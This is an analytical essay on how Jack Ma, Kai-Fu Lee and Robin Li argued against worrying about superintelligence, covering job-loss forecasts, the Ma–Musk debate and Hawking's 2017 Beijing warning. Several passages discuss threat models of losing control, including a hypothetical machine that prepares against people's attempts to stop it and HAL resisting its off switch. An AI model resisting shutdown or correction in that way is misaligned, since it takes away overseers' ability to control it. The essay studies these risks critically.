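Musk overstated his case when he said that "any rate of improvement at all" would eventually make games indistinguishable from reality. If each year's improvement is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds twice the first year's gain. He also left out the argument that Muehlhauser and Russell had made about badly chosen goals, and his picture of a computer getting impatient with people was unrealistic.

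### Can a tool surpass its maker?

Ma's main argument was that people make computers and computers have never made a person, so computers cannot surpass people. CGTN (2019), the state broadcaster's English service, summarised it in much the same way. Both premises were true, but the conclusion follows only if a maker is always superior to what he makes, and there is no reason to believe that. Albert Einstein's parents made him, for example, but he was a better physicist than either of them.

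One of Ma's examples counts against his claim. He said it was stupid to compete with a computer at Go, just as it would be stupid to race a car. He meant that people need not feel humiliated when they lose to a machine, which is sensible. But people built the car, and it is faster than they are. Zhu Shiqi (2016) had made the general point three years earlier, in a report on AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol for the Chinese news site Phoenix. Zhu opened by saying that people have always made tools better than themselves in some respect, so that they could turn to harder things.

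None of the engineers who built Deep Blue could have beaten Kasparov themselves, so their own skill at chess did not limit the machine's. That makes chess a fair test of an argument Ma could have made, that intelligence is different from speed. Ma objected that people had designed chess and Go to play with each other. That is a good reason to keep enjoying the games, but it has no bearing on how good a machine can get.

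Musk hinted at a more general reply when he said that people were not the last step in evolution. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced human beings, so a process can give rise to something smarter than itself. There is also no scientific finding of the kind Ma appealed to. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1948 that a machine above a certain level of complexity could build one more complicated than itself.

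Ma added that people could not even make a mosquito. But engineers do not have to copy nature to outperform it at one task. Airliners fly faster and farther than pigeons, though no one can make a pigeon.

Ma could have made a better argument. GeekWire noted in its report that AI researchers did not expect machines to match people's general intelligence any time soon. Ng and Lee had been saying roughly the same thing, and it was a respectable opinion in 2019. Ma instead made a much bolder claim about all future machines, with much less support.

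### Bad forecasts and good nerves

The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, quoted Ma as saying that most projections about AI were wrong. In the transcript, he makes the claim about human predictions in general. Nobody could have counted them, so his figure of 99.99 per cent is best read as saying that forecasters do badly, which they often do. But if forecasts of disaster are unreliable, so are forecasts of safety, and the claim that machines will never be wiser than people is an especially ambitious one. Ma also predicted that people would live to 120, that his grandchildren would visit 3,000 cities, and that everyone could work three days a week, four hours a day.

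Forecasters can also underestimate machines. Jiang Zhujiu, a Go professional of the highest rank, told Phoenix after AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol that he had expected its first win to come only in the fifth game. He was sure that machines would eventually overtake people at Go, but they did so sooner than he expected. A person who takes Ma's doubts about forecasting seriously should be unsure whether superintelligence is coming, rather than sure that it isn't.

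Ma's remark about street smarts was partly a joke, and it described who fears AI without addressing whether the fear is justified. The description also didn't fit Musk, who feared AI but ran a car company and a rocket company and was as practical as anyone in the hall.

Practical people deserve some credit because they have usually survived many mistakes and learned from them. Ma made this point near the end, when he called mistakes the best assets of human lives and said that people would correct whatever went wrong with AI. People have handled most technologies this way, and it would probably work for most of AI's faults. But correcting a mistake requires a chance to try again, and the worry about superintelligence is that a sufficiently capable system might not allow one.

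*Can machines think efficiently?* (2025) connects the claim that machines will never be smarter than people with what Alan Turing called the "Heads in the Sand" objection. In 1950 Turing described this as the hope that machines cannot think, because the consequences would be too dreadful. He suspected that it appealed most to intellectuals, since they were proudest of thinking. Ma would have disagreed with him about which people were fooling themselves. The label may not fit Ma, who did not sound afraid. He told Musk that he never worried about things he could not solve and let other people solve them. The Next Web's *Elon Musk seemed unhinged ‘debating’ AI with Jack Ma* (2019) quoted this remark with some sympathy.

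### Clever machines and wise people

The best version of Ma's argument is easier to see in Chinese. In English, "clever" and "smart" mean nearly the same thing, so Ma had to explain that cleverness came from knowledge and smartness from experience. On 30 December 2019, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui printed an edited Chinese text of the conversation, taken from a book by the conference's organisers. In that text, Ma says computers may be cleverer (聪明) than people but will not have greater wisdom (智慧).

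Hong Xiaowen, the head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, had made a similar distinction. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) reports that he separated intelligence, intellect and wisdom, and thought machines had reached only intelligence. Ma told Musk he was sure machines would be "much more clever" than people in future, but said that wisdom came from the heart and that computers had chips instead.

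Deep Blue and AlphaGo don't refute this version of the claim, since nobody thinks that either was wise. It may even be true, if wisdom requires feeling and machines never feel anything. But experience is a poor way to distinguish people from machines. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, studied no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had learned entirely from experience, so it was smart by Ma's definition.

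Even if Ma was right that people will stay wiser than machines, it would not follow that they could keep control. He said that smart people know what they want and how to get it, while wise people know what they don't want. A machine that was smart but not wise in this sense would pursue its goal very effectively, with no sense of what it ought to leave alone, which is close to what Muehlhauser feared. Whether people could stop it would depend on whether they noticed in time and whether it had prepared for their attempt. Those are matters of planning and speed, where Ma expected machines to beat people.

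Ma also said that machines do better than people wherever there is logic, and that wrongdoing has logic but love does not. He said that Alibaba's financial affiliate was already teaching AI the tricks criminals use. He concluded that AI would be good at catching criminals, though the same reasoning implies that it would also be good at committing crimes.

Wisdom could help people earlier, while they are still deciding what to build and what to connect it to. For example, according to *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?*, Li Qingcheng, one of the Chinese translators of Kurzweil's book, wanted to constrain the people who make robots because he thought it unreliable to bind the robots themselves by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Ma asked how to keep machines as "toys and tools", but his remedy was to reform education, with more painting, singing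 and dancing, and it is hard to see how that would restrain a machine.

At this point the Wenhui text makes Ma sound surer about control than he did on stage. He had said, vaguely, that people were "smart enough to learn that", but in the Chinese he says they have enough wisdom to control (掌控) AI. The edited text also drops Musk's "famous last words", his hope that the machines would be nice, and his remark that the alternative to machines overtaking people was the end of civilisation. It keeps his flat disagreement with Ma, the line about Zeus, and a warning that some accident might destroy civilisation. In one place it makes Musk gloomier, because he calls himself naturally optimistic in the SHINE transcript but says the opposite in the Chinese. An editor may have made some of these changes just to tidy up a rambling conversation.

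### What the audience talked about

Ma was received rather well, and not only in China. Bloomberg's *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba’s Jack Ma Sound Grounded* judged him the more reasonable of the two, and The Next Web also sided with him. Musk had flown in that morning and sometimes lost his thread, so the response may have reflected Musk's delivery.

People in the hall were less impressed with either man. In BusinessLIVE's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma offer the same old, same old*, a Reuters report, Simon Zhang, who worked in technology, said the conversation was less exciting than he had expected because each man talked about his own topics. Another listener, who gave his name as Cheney, said that Musk had said it all millions of times before and "Jack Ma was just being Jack Ma". Sina Technology, a Chinese news site, posted on Weibo that the opening had been a bit cold. RADII (2019),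 a site about Chinese culture, found many Weibo users saying that Musk looked nervous, and one saying that the two men were not on the same wavelength.

Phoenix asked in a headline whose side internet users were on and published nine comments under it, five of them with Weibo usernames. Two were about working hours. In April Ma had praised the "996" schedule, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, calling it "a huge bliss", according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma draws controversy by lauding overtime work culture* (2019). Now he was recommending a 12-hour week. One user asked what had happened to the promised blessing, and another asked whether people would live on the north-west wind, a Chinese expression for going hungry, for the rest of the week.

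Two more comments were about money, including one that said whatever rich people say is right. The other five compared the two men or their ideas. One of these said that Ma's view was better and smarter, and another said that Musk was to Ma as AI is to humans. None of the comments in the collection discussed whether people could control a superintelligent machine, even though the article above them quoted Musk calling AI humanity's "biggest existential threat".

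These reports do not show that Chinese users were indifferent to the question. Even if Phoenix had picked nine comments at random and none mentioned control, up to 28 per cent of all comments could still have done so, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. An editor choosing comments for a light article will also prefer the funny ones. Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) said that the conversation went viral on social media but gave no number of views. None of these reports quotes Zhihu, where people had room to answer Ma properly. Only systematic studies of online discussion could show how many did.

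## The claim that lost jobs are the real threat

Jack Ma told Elon Musk that he did not worry much about jobs, but Kai-Fu Lee worried about them a great deal and gave this as a reason to talk less about superintelligence. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2017 opinion article for the New York Times, Lee called the singularity an interesting subject but "not pressing". He wrote that it might not arrive for hundreds of years, if ever, and he expected mass unemployment much sooner.

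### From loan officers to dependent countries

Lee described the AI of the day as a "spreadsheet on steroids". In his example, a program uses past borrowers' repayment records to decide who should get a loan, with the goal of maximizing the lender's profit. He expected such software gradually to replace bank tellers, telemarketers, paralegals and radiologists, and then drivers and factory workers once it could control vehicles and robots.

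Lee thought AI would remove jobs, mostly low-paid ones, without replacing them, while the firms that made or used it became enormously profitable. One of his examples was a company that could issue 30 million loans a year with hardly any staff, and he mentioned that his own firm had invested in one. People often object that new technology also creates jobs. Lee accepted this for the Industrial Revolution, which took work from artisans and gave it to people on assembly lines, but he didn't expect it to be true of AI.

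Lee thought most of the money from AI would go to the United States and China, because a company with more data makes a better product, which brings in more users and so more data. Those two countries could tax their AI companies to support the unemployed, but most others would have none to tax. He expected these other countries to become economically dependent on the United States or China, taking welfare payments in return for letting its companies keep profiting from their citizens.

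### What Chinese readers got

Two days after the article appeared in print, Huanqiu, the website of the state-run newspaper Global Times, published a Chinese summary. Zhang (2017), in *李开复、马云所见略同:AI正在引发行业大革命* ("Kai-Fu Lee and Jack Ma think alike: AI is setting off a great revolution in industry"), kept the list of threatened jobs, the huge profits and the two dominant countries, but moved the singularity, which Lee had discussed at the start, to the last few lines. The summary replaced Lee's "if ever" with a flatter statement that such machines, if they came, would be hundreds of years away.

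Zhang left out Lee's plan for supporting the unemployed and his reason for thinking that AI would not create new jobs the way earlier machines had. Lee had also disclosed that his firm had invested in a loan company, but Huanqiu's readers learned only that, according to Lee, all this was already happening.

The China Association for Science and Technology's journal, *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报), changed Lee's article more. In July, Zhu Yehua grouped Lee with Musk and Stephen Hawking in a piece on whether AI threatens humanity, under a heading about "AI threat theory". Zhu wrote that Lee, unlike those who had warned about jobs before, was raising AI's effect on the world order, though most of Lee's article was about jobs. Zhu also left out Lee's view that the singularity was not pressing.

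One sentence has a different meaning in Zhu's quotation. Lee had written that AI products would transform the world, "not always for the better". Zhu's version says that AI "does not entirely bend to human will" (并不完全以人类的意志为转移), which sounds like a fear of losing control. Zhu and Zhang share several long phrases, and Zhang's summary switches once to the first person, so both probably drew on the same Chinese translation. If so, the phrase about human will may come from the translator. Zhu kept Lee's remark that AI is a tool and not a form of intelligence.

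That year Lee's firm, Sinovation Ventures, gave Chinese readers a fuller account of his views by posting a Chinese version of his interview with Quartz. In it he said he feared that AI would make poor regions poorer and feed extremism, but also that real-life AI was nothing to fear because it had no self-awareness or desires. He was evidently answering two different questions, but a hurried reader could easily take the second answer as covering both.

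### Half of all jobs, by several dates

The New York Times article contained no percentage or deadline, but Lee gave both elsewhere. Jason Ma (2024), in *李开复早年预测:到2027年人工智能将取代一半人类工作* ("Kai-Fu Lee's early prediction: AI will replace half of human jobs by 2027"), quoted his best-known forecast, which he made to the broadcaster CNBC in the same year that he gave Quartz a ten-year deadline. Xing's *Shaping a smart world* (2017), in China Daily, described a book Lee co-wrote, which included a rule of thumb for identifying the jobs that would disappear. He was vaguer about dates in *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an IEEE Spectrum interview about *AI Superpowers*. He made two more forecasts in January 2019. One was for the Daily Mail, and China Daily's *李开复:15年内,全球半数工作将被人工智能取代* (2019) ("Half the world's jobs within 15 years") reprinted it in Chinese and English. The other was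 for the American programme 60 Minutes, as CBS News' *Venture capitalist* announced.

| When | Share | Wording | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% of human jobs | AI "will probably replace" them | None at first; later ten years | Jason Ma |
| 2017 | 50% of occupations | Will be automated | Ten years (2027) | Quartz |
| 2017 | About 50% of jobs | AI will replace those needing "less than five seconds of thinking" | "Near future" | Xing |
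| 2018 | About 50% of the world's jobs | "In danger" | 15, 20 or 30 years (2033 to 2048) | IEEE Spectrum |
| January 2019 | Half of current jobs | AI will take them over | Within 15 years (2034) | China Daily |
| January 2019 | 40% of the world's jobs | AI will displace them | As soon as 15 years (2034) | CBS News |

The forecast share of jobs hardly changed, but within two years the deadline moved from 2027 to 2034 or later. Reisinger (2019), in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, wrote that robots would replace the workers, whereas Fox News reported the same forecast as meaning that machines "could" do the jobs. This difference matters even more than the dates, because a machine may be able to do a job for decades before an employer buys it. Supermarkets, for example, have had self-service tills since the 1990s and still employ cashiers.

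Other forecasters' estimates varied widely. Quartz reported Lee's figure alongside an Oxford estimate that machines would take over 47 per cent of American jobs in the coming decades, and a 2016 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that only 5 per cent of the 830 occupations it had studied would become fully automated. The Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, had actually said that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk. Later in 2017, Lee cited them as having found that AI would replace half of human jobs.

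Some Chinese scientists doubted that the jobs would disappear. Zhu quoted Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that people in workplaces that actually used AI had not lost their jobs but had moved into supervising the machines.

### Paying people to care for each other

Lee first considered retraining people for work that needs a human touch, but questioned whether there would be enough of it. "How many bartenders does a society really need?" he asked in the New York Times. He proposed "service jobs of love", such as taking an older person to the doctor or mentoring children at an orphanage. The government would pay for them through a conditional basic income for people in need who either trained for new work or volunteered for a set number of hours. He admitted that taxes would have to be high.

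By September 2018, Lee had turned this into a "social investment stipend", which he proposed in the Wall Street Journal essay. The state would pay a decent salary to people who did care work, served their community or studied. Eligible work would include raising one's own young children and recording old people's memories of a neighbourhood. He rejected the unconditional basic income popular in Silicon Valley because he thought it would only numb the pain. His firm also issued the essay in Chinese, so Chinese readers who had missed the remedy in Huanqiu's summary fifteen months earlier could now read it.

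A society might want this scheme even if AI destroyed no jobs, since a lot of care goes unpaid. But it seems unlikely to work on the scale that Lee's forecast required. In 2017 China had roughly 770 million workers and about 158 million people aged 65 or over. If half the workers lost their jobs and all of them went to look after the elderly, there would be more than two full-time companions for every old person. Training and childcare would absorb some of these workers. Lee said that the state's ability to pay would depend on how fast AI hit each economy.

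Because of passages like these, people often describe Lee as an optimist, as in Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*. He was hopeful about how people could respond to AI, but alarmed about AI itself. He told IEEE Spectrum that many people who lost their work would become depressed, which could lead to suicide and drug abuse. In the Wall Street Journal essay, he feared a new caste system and wrote that past upheavals might look minor by comparison if governments left the AI economy alone. He did not think the machines would cause these harms on their own initiative.

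### Does one worry crowd out another?

Lee put the substitution most plainly in the summer of 2017, a few weeks after the New York Times article. Lee, in *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that it was imperative to focus on job loss "rather than talking about dystopia, singularity, or super-intelligence". The full argument needs something like these steps:

1. Job loss is nearer and more certain than superintelligence.
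2. People have only so much attention to give to the dangers of AI.
3. Attention to superintelligence therefore leaves less for jobs.
4. So people should attend to jobs instead.

Lee argued for the first step but did not state the next two. Even the first does not settle priorities, which also depend on how bad the danger would be and whether anyone can do something about it. A dripping tap is nearer and more certain than a house fire, but most homeowners sensibly insure against the fire as well as fixing the tap. In the same essay, Lee conceded that he could not "absolutely" guarantee that scientists would never build machines that might truly threaten people.

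Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, showing people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, stressed the harm it was already doing, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

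This is fairly good evidence against crowding out in the minds of individual readers. It is weaker evidence about governments, because ministers' time and research budgets are limited in a way that a reader's capacity for worry may not be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms harder to see. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. Attention to present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

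People still make this argument. In 2023 Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The essay *Big bang, low bar* asks in reply why people should not care about both.

Some people worried about both job losses and superintelligence when Lee was writing. Hawking, whom Lee's readers knew for his warnings about the end of humanity, had written in the Guardian in 2016 that AI would probably spread job losses to the middle classes. According to Zhu, Hawking expected only caring, creative and supervisory work to remain, which is very close to Lee's list. The two problems also call for different experts, so an economist designing a stipend for carers would not otherwise have been working out how to give a machine the right goal.

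### Jack Ma's thirty years of pain

Huanqiu's headline about Lee and Ma thinking alike was fair for June 2017. That April, Ma had told a conference of entrepreneurs in Zhengzhou that the next 30 years would bring the world much more pain than happiness. TechCentral's *Internet will bring decades of pain* (2017) makes clear that he was talking about the internet disrupting jobs and that robots were only part of this, whereas Zhang's summary blamed the unhappiness on AI alone. Cendrowski (2017) reported in *Alibaba's Jack Ma Expects the World to Experience Decades of 'Pain'* that Ma wanted policies on AI to soften the job losses.

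Ma went further in June, at an Alibaba event in Detroit. Axios' *Jack Ma* (2017) quotes him as reasoning that the first technology revolution caused the First World War, the second caused the Second, and a third was now under way. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and the steam engine had been in use for more than a century by 1914. Ma said that people should repair the roof while it still worked, and that one of the best ways to create jobs was to help small businesses sell their goods across borders, which is how Alibaba makes its money. Sabin, who covered the interview for the American site Inverse, noted that Ma, unlike Musk, feared unemployment and did not expect machines to rise up and kill people.

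By September 2017 Ma sounded calmer. He told WRAL TechWire (2017) that the new technology would destroy a lot of jobs but also create a lot, and that the question was whether people would be ready for them. In Shanghai two years later, he told Musk, "First, we're gonna have enough jobs. Second, we don't need a lot of jobs." He said that people had worried about technology taking their work for 200 years and had ended up with more of it, an argument Lee had rejected. Xinhua called this a rosy picture.

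Ma's long-term forecast barely changed. He had already predicted a four-day week of four-hour days, according to Segarra's report from Detroit. In 2019 he left out the decades of pain he had said would come first, although only two of the thirty years he predicted had passed. He still warned that everyone would be in trouble if schools did not change, according to Boreham and Ding's transcript.

### The forecast, with a year to run

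In March 2024 Lee told a Fortune conference in Hong Kong that his forecast for 2027 was "uncannily accurate", as Jason Ma reported. As of December 2026, nothing close to half of all jobs has gone. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). In *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI since May 2023, or about one American job in 750. The count leaves out people whom firms never hired, but it would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for the forecast to be right. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend, though Lee had expected AI to create few new jobs.

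Lee was more accurate about which jobs would go first. In 2019 he put telemarketers and customer support at the top of his list, and call centres have started to shrink. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centres employed 5.3 per cent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Young workers may be affected more widely. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Those jobs include programming, although Lee had listed computer engineers as safe.

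There is less evidence for China, because the official statistics do not separate jobs lost to AI from other losses. Urban unemployment averaged about 5.2 per cent in 2025, but among people aged 16 to 24 who were not studying it reached 18.9 per cent that August. AI may explain some of this, but the youth rate had already reached 19.9 per cent in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2022 figure comes from an older measure that included students.

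Lee has changed his mind about some of this. In 2025 he told the People's Daily that AI would create many entirely new jobs. In 2019 he had listed fruit pickers, dishwashers and warehouse workers among those most at risk, but Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports that he recommended manual work because robots are not yet nearly as capable as AI models.

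Lee's forecast looks much stronger if it means only that machines could do half of people's jobs, and he may have had this in mind in 2024, when he defended it by saying that people had thought him too aggressive until generative AI came out. But in 2018 he had written that the coming job losses needed only the spread of existing tools, not a new scientific breakthrough. Generative AI seemed to prove him right about jobs, but it was also the best evidence that machines were gaining general abilities much faster than he had expected. Lee had treated job loss and superintelligence as competing for attention, yet both depend on how capable machines become, so the progress that made him more confident about job losses should also have made him more worried about superintelligence.

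## The claim that falling behind is the greater danger

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, worried about falling behind. He promoted AI as hard as Kai-Fu Lee did, but for years he mentioned superintelligence only rarely and briefly. He constantly said that AI would determine which countries and companies prospered, and that China had a rare chance to get ahead. If the chance is that good and will not last, spending time on remote dangers could mean missing it. Li did not make this argument explicitly before 2023, so readers have to infer it from his speeches.

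### A Manhattan Project for AI

In March 2015 Li proposed a national programme called "China Brain". He was a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each spring alongside the legislature. *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology* (Meng, 2015) quoted him as saying that AI would have a profound influence on "the competitiveness of a nation". He made the case in the Great Hall of the People on 9 March, and Huanqiu reported the speech at length.

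Li's models were the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project, which he said had sped up innovation in the United States and given American industry its lead. Other governments were already investing in AI. Li said that the Pentagon's research agency had supported the use of AI in fields such as warfare, intelligence analysis and medicine since 2010, and he put the expected cost of the European Union's Human Brain Project at €1.19 billion. He argued that China was not far behind in AI, so a national push would let it "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车).

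He wanted the state to pay for a shared platform of several hundred thousand servers. Teams would compete for support, which he compared to choosing horses by racing them instead of judging them by eye. His list of technologies included speech recognition, driverless cars and military robots, and he said AI would speed up the use of unmanned weapons. Baidu worked on several of the civilian technologies and could expect to benefit. Huanqiu's report doesn't mention how any of this would be made safe.

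The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for Li's argument because it continued after Germany had dropped out of the race. The physicists who pressed for the project feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany had scaled back its own effort in 1942, but the Allies were not sure of this until late 1944. Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all the other scientists stayed.

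### Breakfast with Musk and Gates

Li hosted a breakfast session with Bill Gates and Elon Musk at the Boao Forum on 29 March 2015. According to *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes* (Wan, 2015), Gates liked the idea of China paying for more basic research but warned the audience about Japan. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry launched a project to build a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers, and Gates thought it had picked the wrong goals and methods. The project also made Americans fear that they were about to lose the lead in computing, and the Pentagon responded with a programme that cost about a billion dollars. The fear was mistaken, and the Japanese machines never became a commercial success.

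According to a transcript that Luke Muehlhauser published, Li pressed Musk on AI safety by reminding him of his remark that advancing AI was like summoning a demon. Li then quoted his own chief scientist, Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Musk called the analogy radically inaccurate and compared AI instead with nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it is hard. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, reports that Musk wanted people to put "vastly more effort" into AI safety than into advancing AI. Three weeks earlier, Li had cited the Manhattan Project as an example of how to win.

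Gates sided with Musk, and 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quotes his reason. He said evolution has given people a general method for turning experience into knowledge, but it runs on a slow computer with little memory. People can pass on what they know only by talking, and each child has to learn to walk from scratch. A machine running the same method would have none of these handicaps, so it might pass the human level before its builders noticed it had got there. He asked of people who dismissed the concern, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Tegmark's *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (2015) repeats the question approvingly.

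Li did not say whether he agreed with Ng, and a host may quote a colleague only to provoke a guest, so his question is weak evidence of what he thought. But the exchange shows that by early 2015 he knew the argument for superintelligence risk and had heard two of the most famous people in his industry defend it in person.

China Daily softened the exchange. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015) quotes Musk as saying that safety is "required and necessary" and that "our direction is right, but we cannot rush", but omits his demand that safety get more effort than progress. Another China Daily report (2015) did mention Bostrom's book, but followed it with a baffling quotation, attributed to Musk, about choosing "mathematical models of the evolution of man". This is probably Gates's point about evolution, garbled by translation into Chinese and back into English.

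### From silence to "never"

Over the next two years Li talked about AI constantly, mostly about how it could help sell things. NetEase's *Li Yanhong* reproduces in full a talk he gave at a Cambridge forum in September 2016. He described software that listened to sales calls and prompted new staff with the best reply. He also described identifying people who had not decided whether to see the film *Warcraft* and advertising to them. He called Alan Turing the most inspiring genius of all, but did not mention that Turing had said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

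That November, at the state-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he declared the mobile internet era over and said AI was the next opportunity. China Daily's *What did the big names say during the 3rd WIC?* (2016) reports that he was excited every time he thought about what AI might bring to "every country". The subtitle of his 2017 book, *智能革命* ("The intelligence revolution"), is about welcoming the changes that AI will make to society, the economy and culture.

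Others in the industry were more willing to discuss the subject. Sogou's Wang Xiaochuan and the head of the speech-recognition company iFlytek took part in a television debate at Boao in March 2016. Four of the six panellists thought AI would defeat human intelligence before 2045, according to the Boao Forum for Asia's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Li took up safety in May 2018, when he announced four principles for AI at a trade fair in Guiyang. The highest was that AI must be safe and controllable. Another was that AI should help people learn and grow, not surpass or replace them. His example of the danger was hackers taking over a driverless car and using it as a weapon. Baidu again spoke of safety and controllability when it joined the Partnership on AI, an international industry body, later that year, and cited a safety report on driverless cars as evidence.

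Li first clearly dismissed the risk in August 2018. Asked about robots taking over, he said, "It is not a problem at all" (Chen, 2018, *Baidu's Robin Li*). He explained that Baidu's researchers kept finding the work harder than they had imagined and that AGI was still far off. His answer sounds like a denial of any risk, but the reason he gave supports only the view that the risk is distant. In the same speech, he said that Baidu's aim was "to make machines think like humans".

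Li was more careful a month later, when he came closest to granting Musk's point. In the South China Morning Post's *Baidu CEO Robin Li says artificial intelligence will have much bigger impact*, he said one of the things "we need to worry about" was how to make sure that technology does not get out of control and do bad things to mankind. He still saw more opportunities than threats.

China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019) reports that in March 2019 Li said people need not worry about AI surpassing and dominating them, because the technology had not reached that stage "and never will". The article gives no reason for the "never". Li still supported rules for AI, although he ruled out the outcome that would make them matter most. The same article includes his proposal that the government organise research into AI ethics. Days later, he told the conference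 that people would benefit more from AI if they dealt properly with "the new relationship between machines and humans", according to Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019). Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, submitted his own proposal for ethical rules, as Meng (2019) reports in *China’s tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*.

In October 2019, when Baidu's share price had fallen 36 per cent that year, Robin Li said back in Wuzhen that AI "will not destroy human beings but will give people eternal life". Jane Zhang reports his explanation in *Baidu's founder and CEO paints bullish outlook for AI investments*: people could store their memories, emotions and consciousness in the cloud, and machines could learn how they thought, so that their descendants could consult them. This might help the descendants, but it is a stretch to call it eternal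 life for the person who died, and it has no bearing on whether AI could destroy anyone.

Before 2023, Li said only a few sentences directly about superintelligence, nearly all within fourteen months in 2018 and 2019. Before that, he promoted AI and left the rebuttals to Ng. Unlike Ng and Lee, he never argued the point at length.

Robin Li's best-known remark came at a conference in Tianjin in May 2023, two months after Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie. He said that "the biggest threat to humanity" was not the uncertainty that innovation brings but the unpredictable risks of carrying on by inertia without inventing anything (Pandaily, *Baidu's Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans*). He was talking about jobs, though out of context the line can sound like a reply to people who feared extinction. China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) led with his promise that large models would create more jobs.

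A year later in Paris, Li said that AGI was more than ten years away and that nobody knew how to build it. He feared that AI was "not improving fast enough", according to NBC Bay Area. Yicai Global reports that he said generative AI or AGI could give a country the productivity of eight billion people, a hundred times the population he gave for France (he said about 80 million, but it is nearer 68 million). Someone who expects anything like that has good reason to want it soon, and also to ask who will be in charge of it.

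### Hawking's warning and the panel that followed

At the end of April 2017, Stephen Hawking opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing by video. He said AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and he gave a fairly complete argument for superintelligence risk. He saw no real difference between what a brain and a computer could achieve, so he thought a computer could in theory exceed human intelligence. He warned that an intelligence explosion might follow and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He said the existing tools for directing AI were inadequate, and suggested that everyone might "stop for a moment" and work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable.

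Hawking also explained why nobody was likely to stop. Once AI research becomes valuable, he said, even small improvements in performance are worth large sums, which attracts more investment.

The transcript in 知识分子 gives Hawking's speech in English and Chinese, and the Chinese loses two of his points. Hawking asked whether "dystopic" outcomes were possible. The English text has "days topic", probably a spelling meant to help his speech synthesiser, and the translator made the sentence ask whether "such topics nowadays" could become reality. Hawking also joked that an off switch had been no help to the scientists on the spaceship with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Chinese version omits the off switch and says only that HAL does not let the scientists into the pod. The translation preserves his main warning, which was about losing control of a superintelligence.

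Chinese technology figures then put questions to him, which the host read out:

| Who asked | What they asked | Hawking's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee | How can anyone restrain the big internet companies? | Ban the use of personal data, and encrypt everything |
| Fu Sheng, head of the app maker Cheetah Mobile | Is the soul a quantum phenomenon? | The soul belongs with the afterlife, a fairy story |
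| Zhang Yaqin | What comes after data-driven computing and AI as a way of understanding the universe? | A quantum theory that includes gravity |
| Shoucheng Zhang | What human achievement would he describe to aliens? | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fermat's last theorem |
| Hu Haiquan, musician and investor | Could any disaster of humanity's own making wipe it out? | Overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change, lack of water |

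The host asked for three books, and Weibo users sent in two more questions, one about what people should do in life and one about what would drive the next revolution. None of the eight questions concerned controlling a superintelligent machine. Hawking raised control himself when he answered the question about the next revolution. Only Hu asked about extinction, and Hawking left AI off his list. The questioners had probably sent in their questions beforehand, so they may not have known what he would say.

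Lee noted that Hawking often spoke of restraining AI, but said that restraining people was harder. He argued that the internet giants could not discipline themselves because the profits were too tempting.

He and Zhang then joined a panel on leadership in the age of AI. According to TechNode, Zhang said that AI "could mean China leading the world" because China had more data than anyone else and, since 2014, more AI researchers than the United States. Lee agreed about the data and said that China's fastest-growing start-ups all had AI scientists behind the scenes. TechNode's reporter called the timing "slightly unfortunate". The article records no reply to Hawking from either man, though such a short report could easily have omitted one.

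Zhang eventually answered him in May 2023, after leaving Baidu for Tsinghua University, by signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Is caution the bigger risk?

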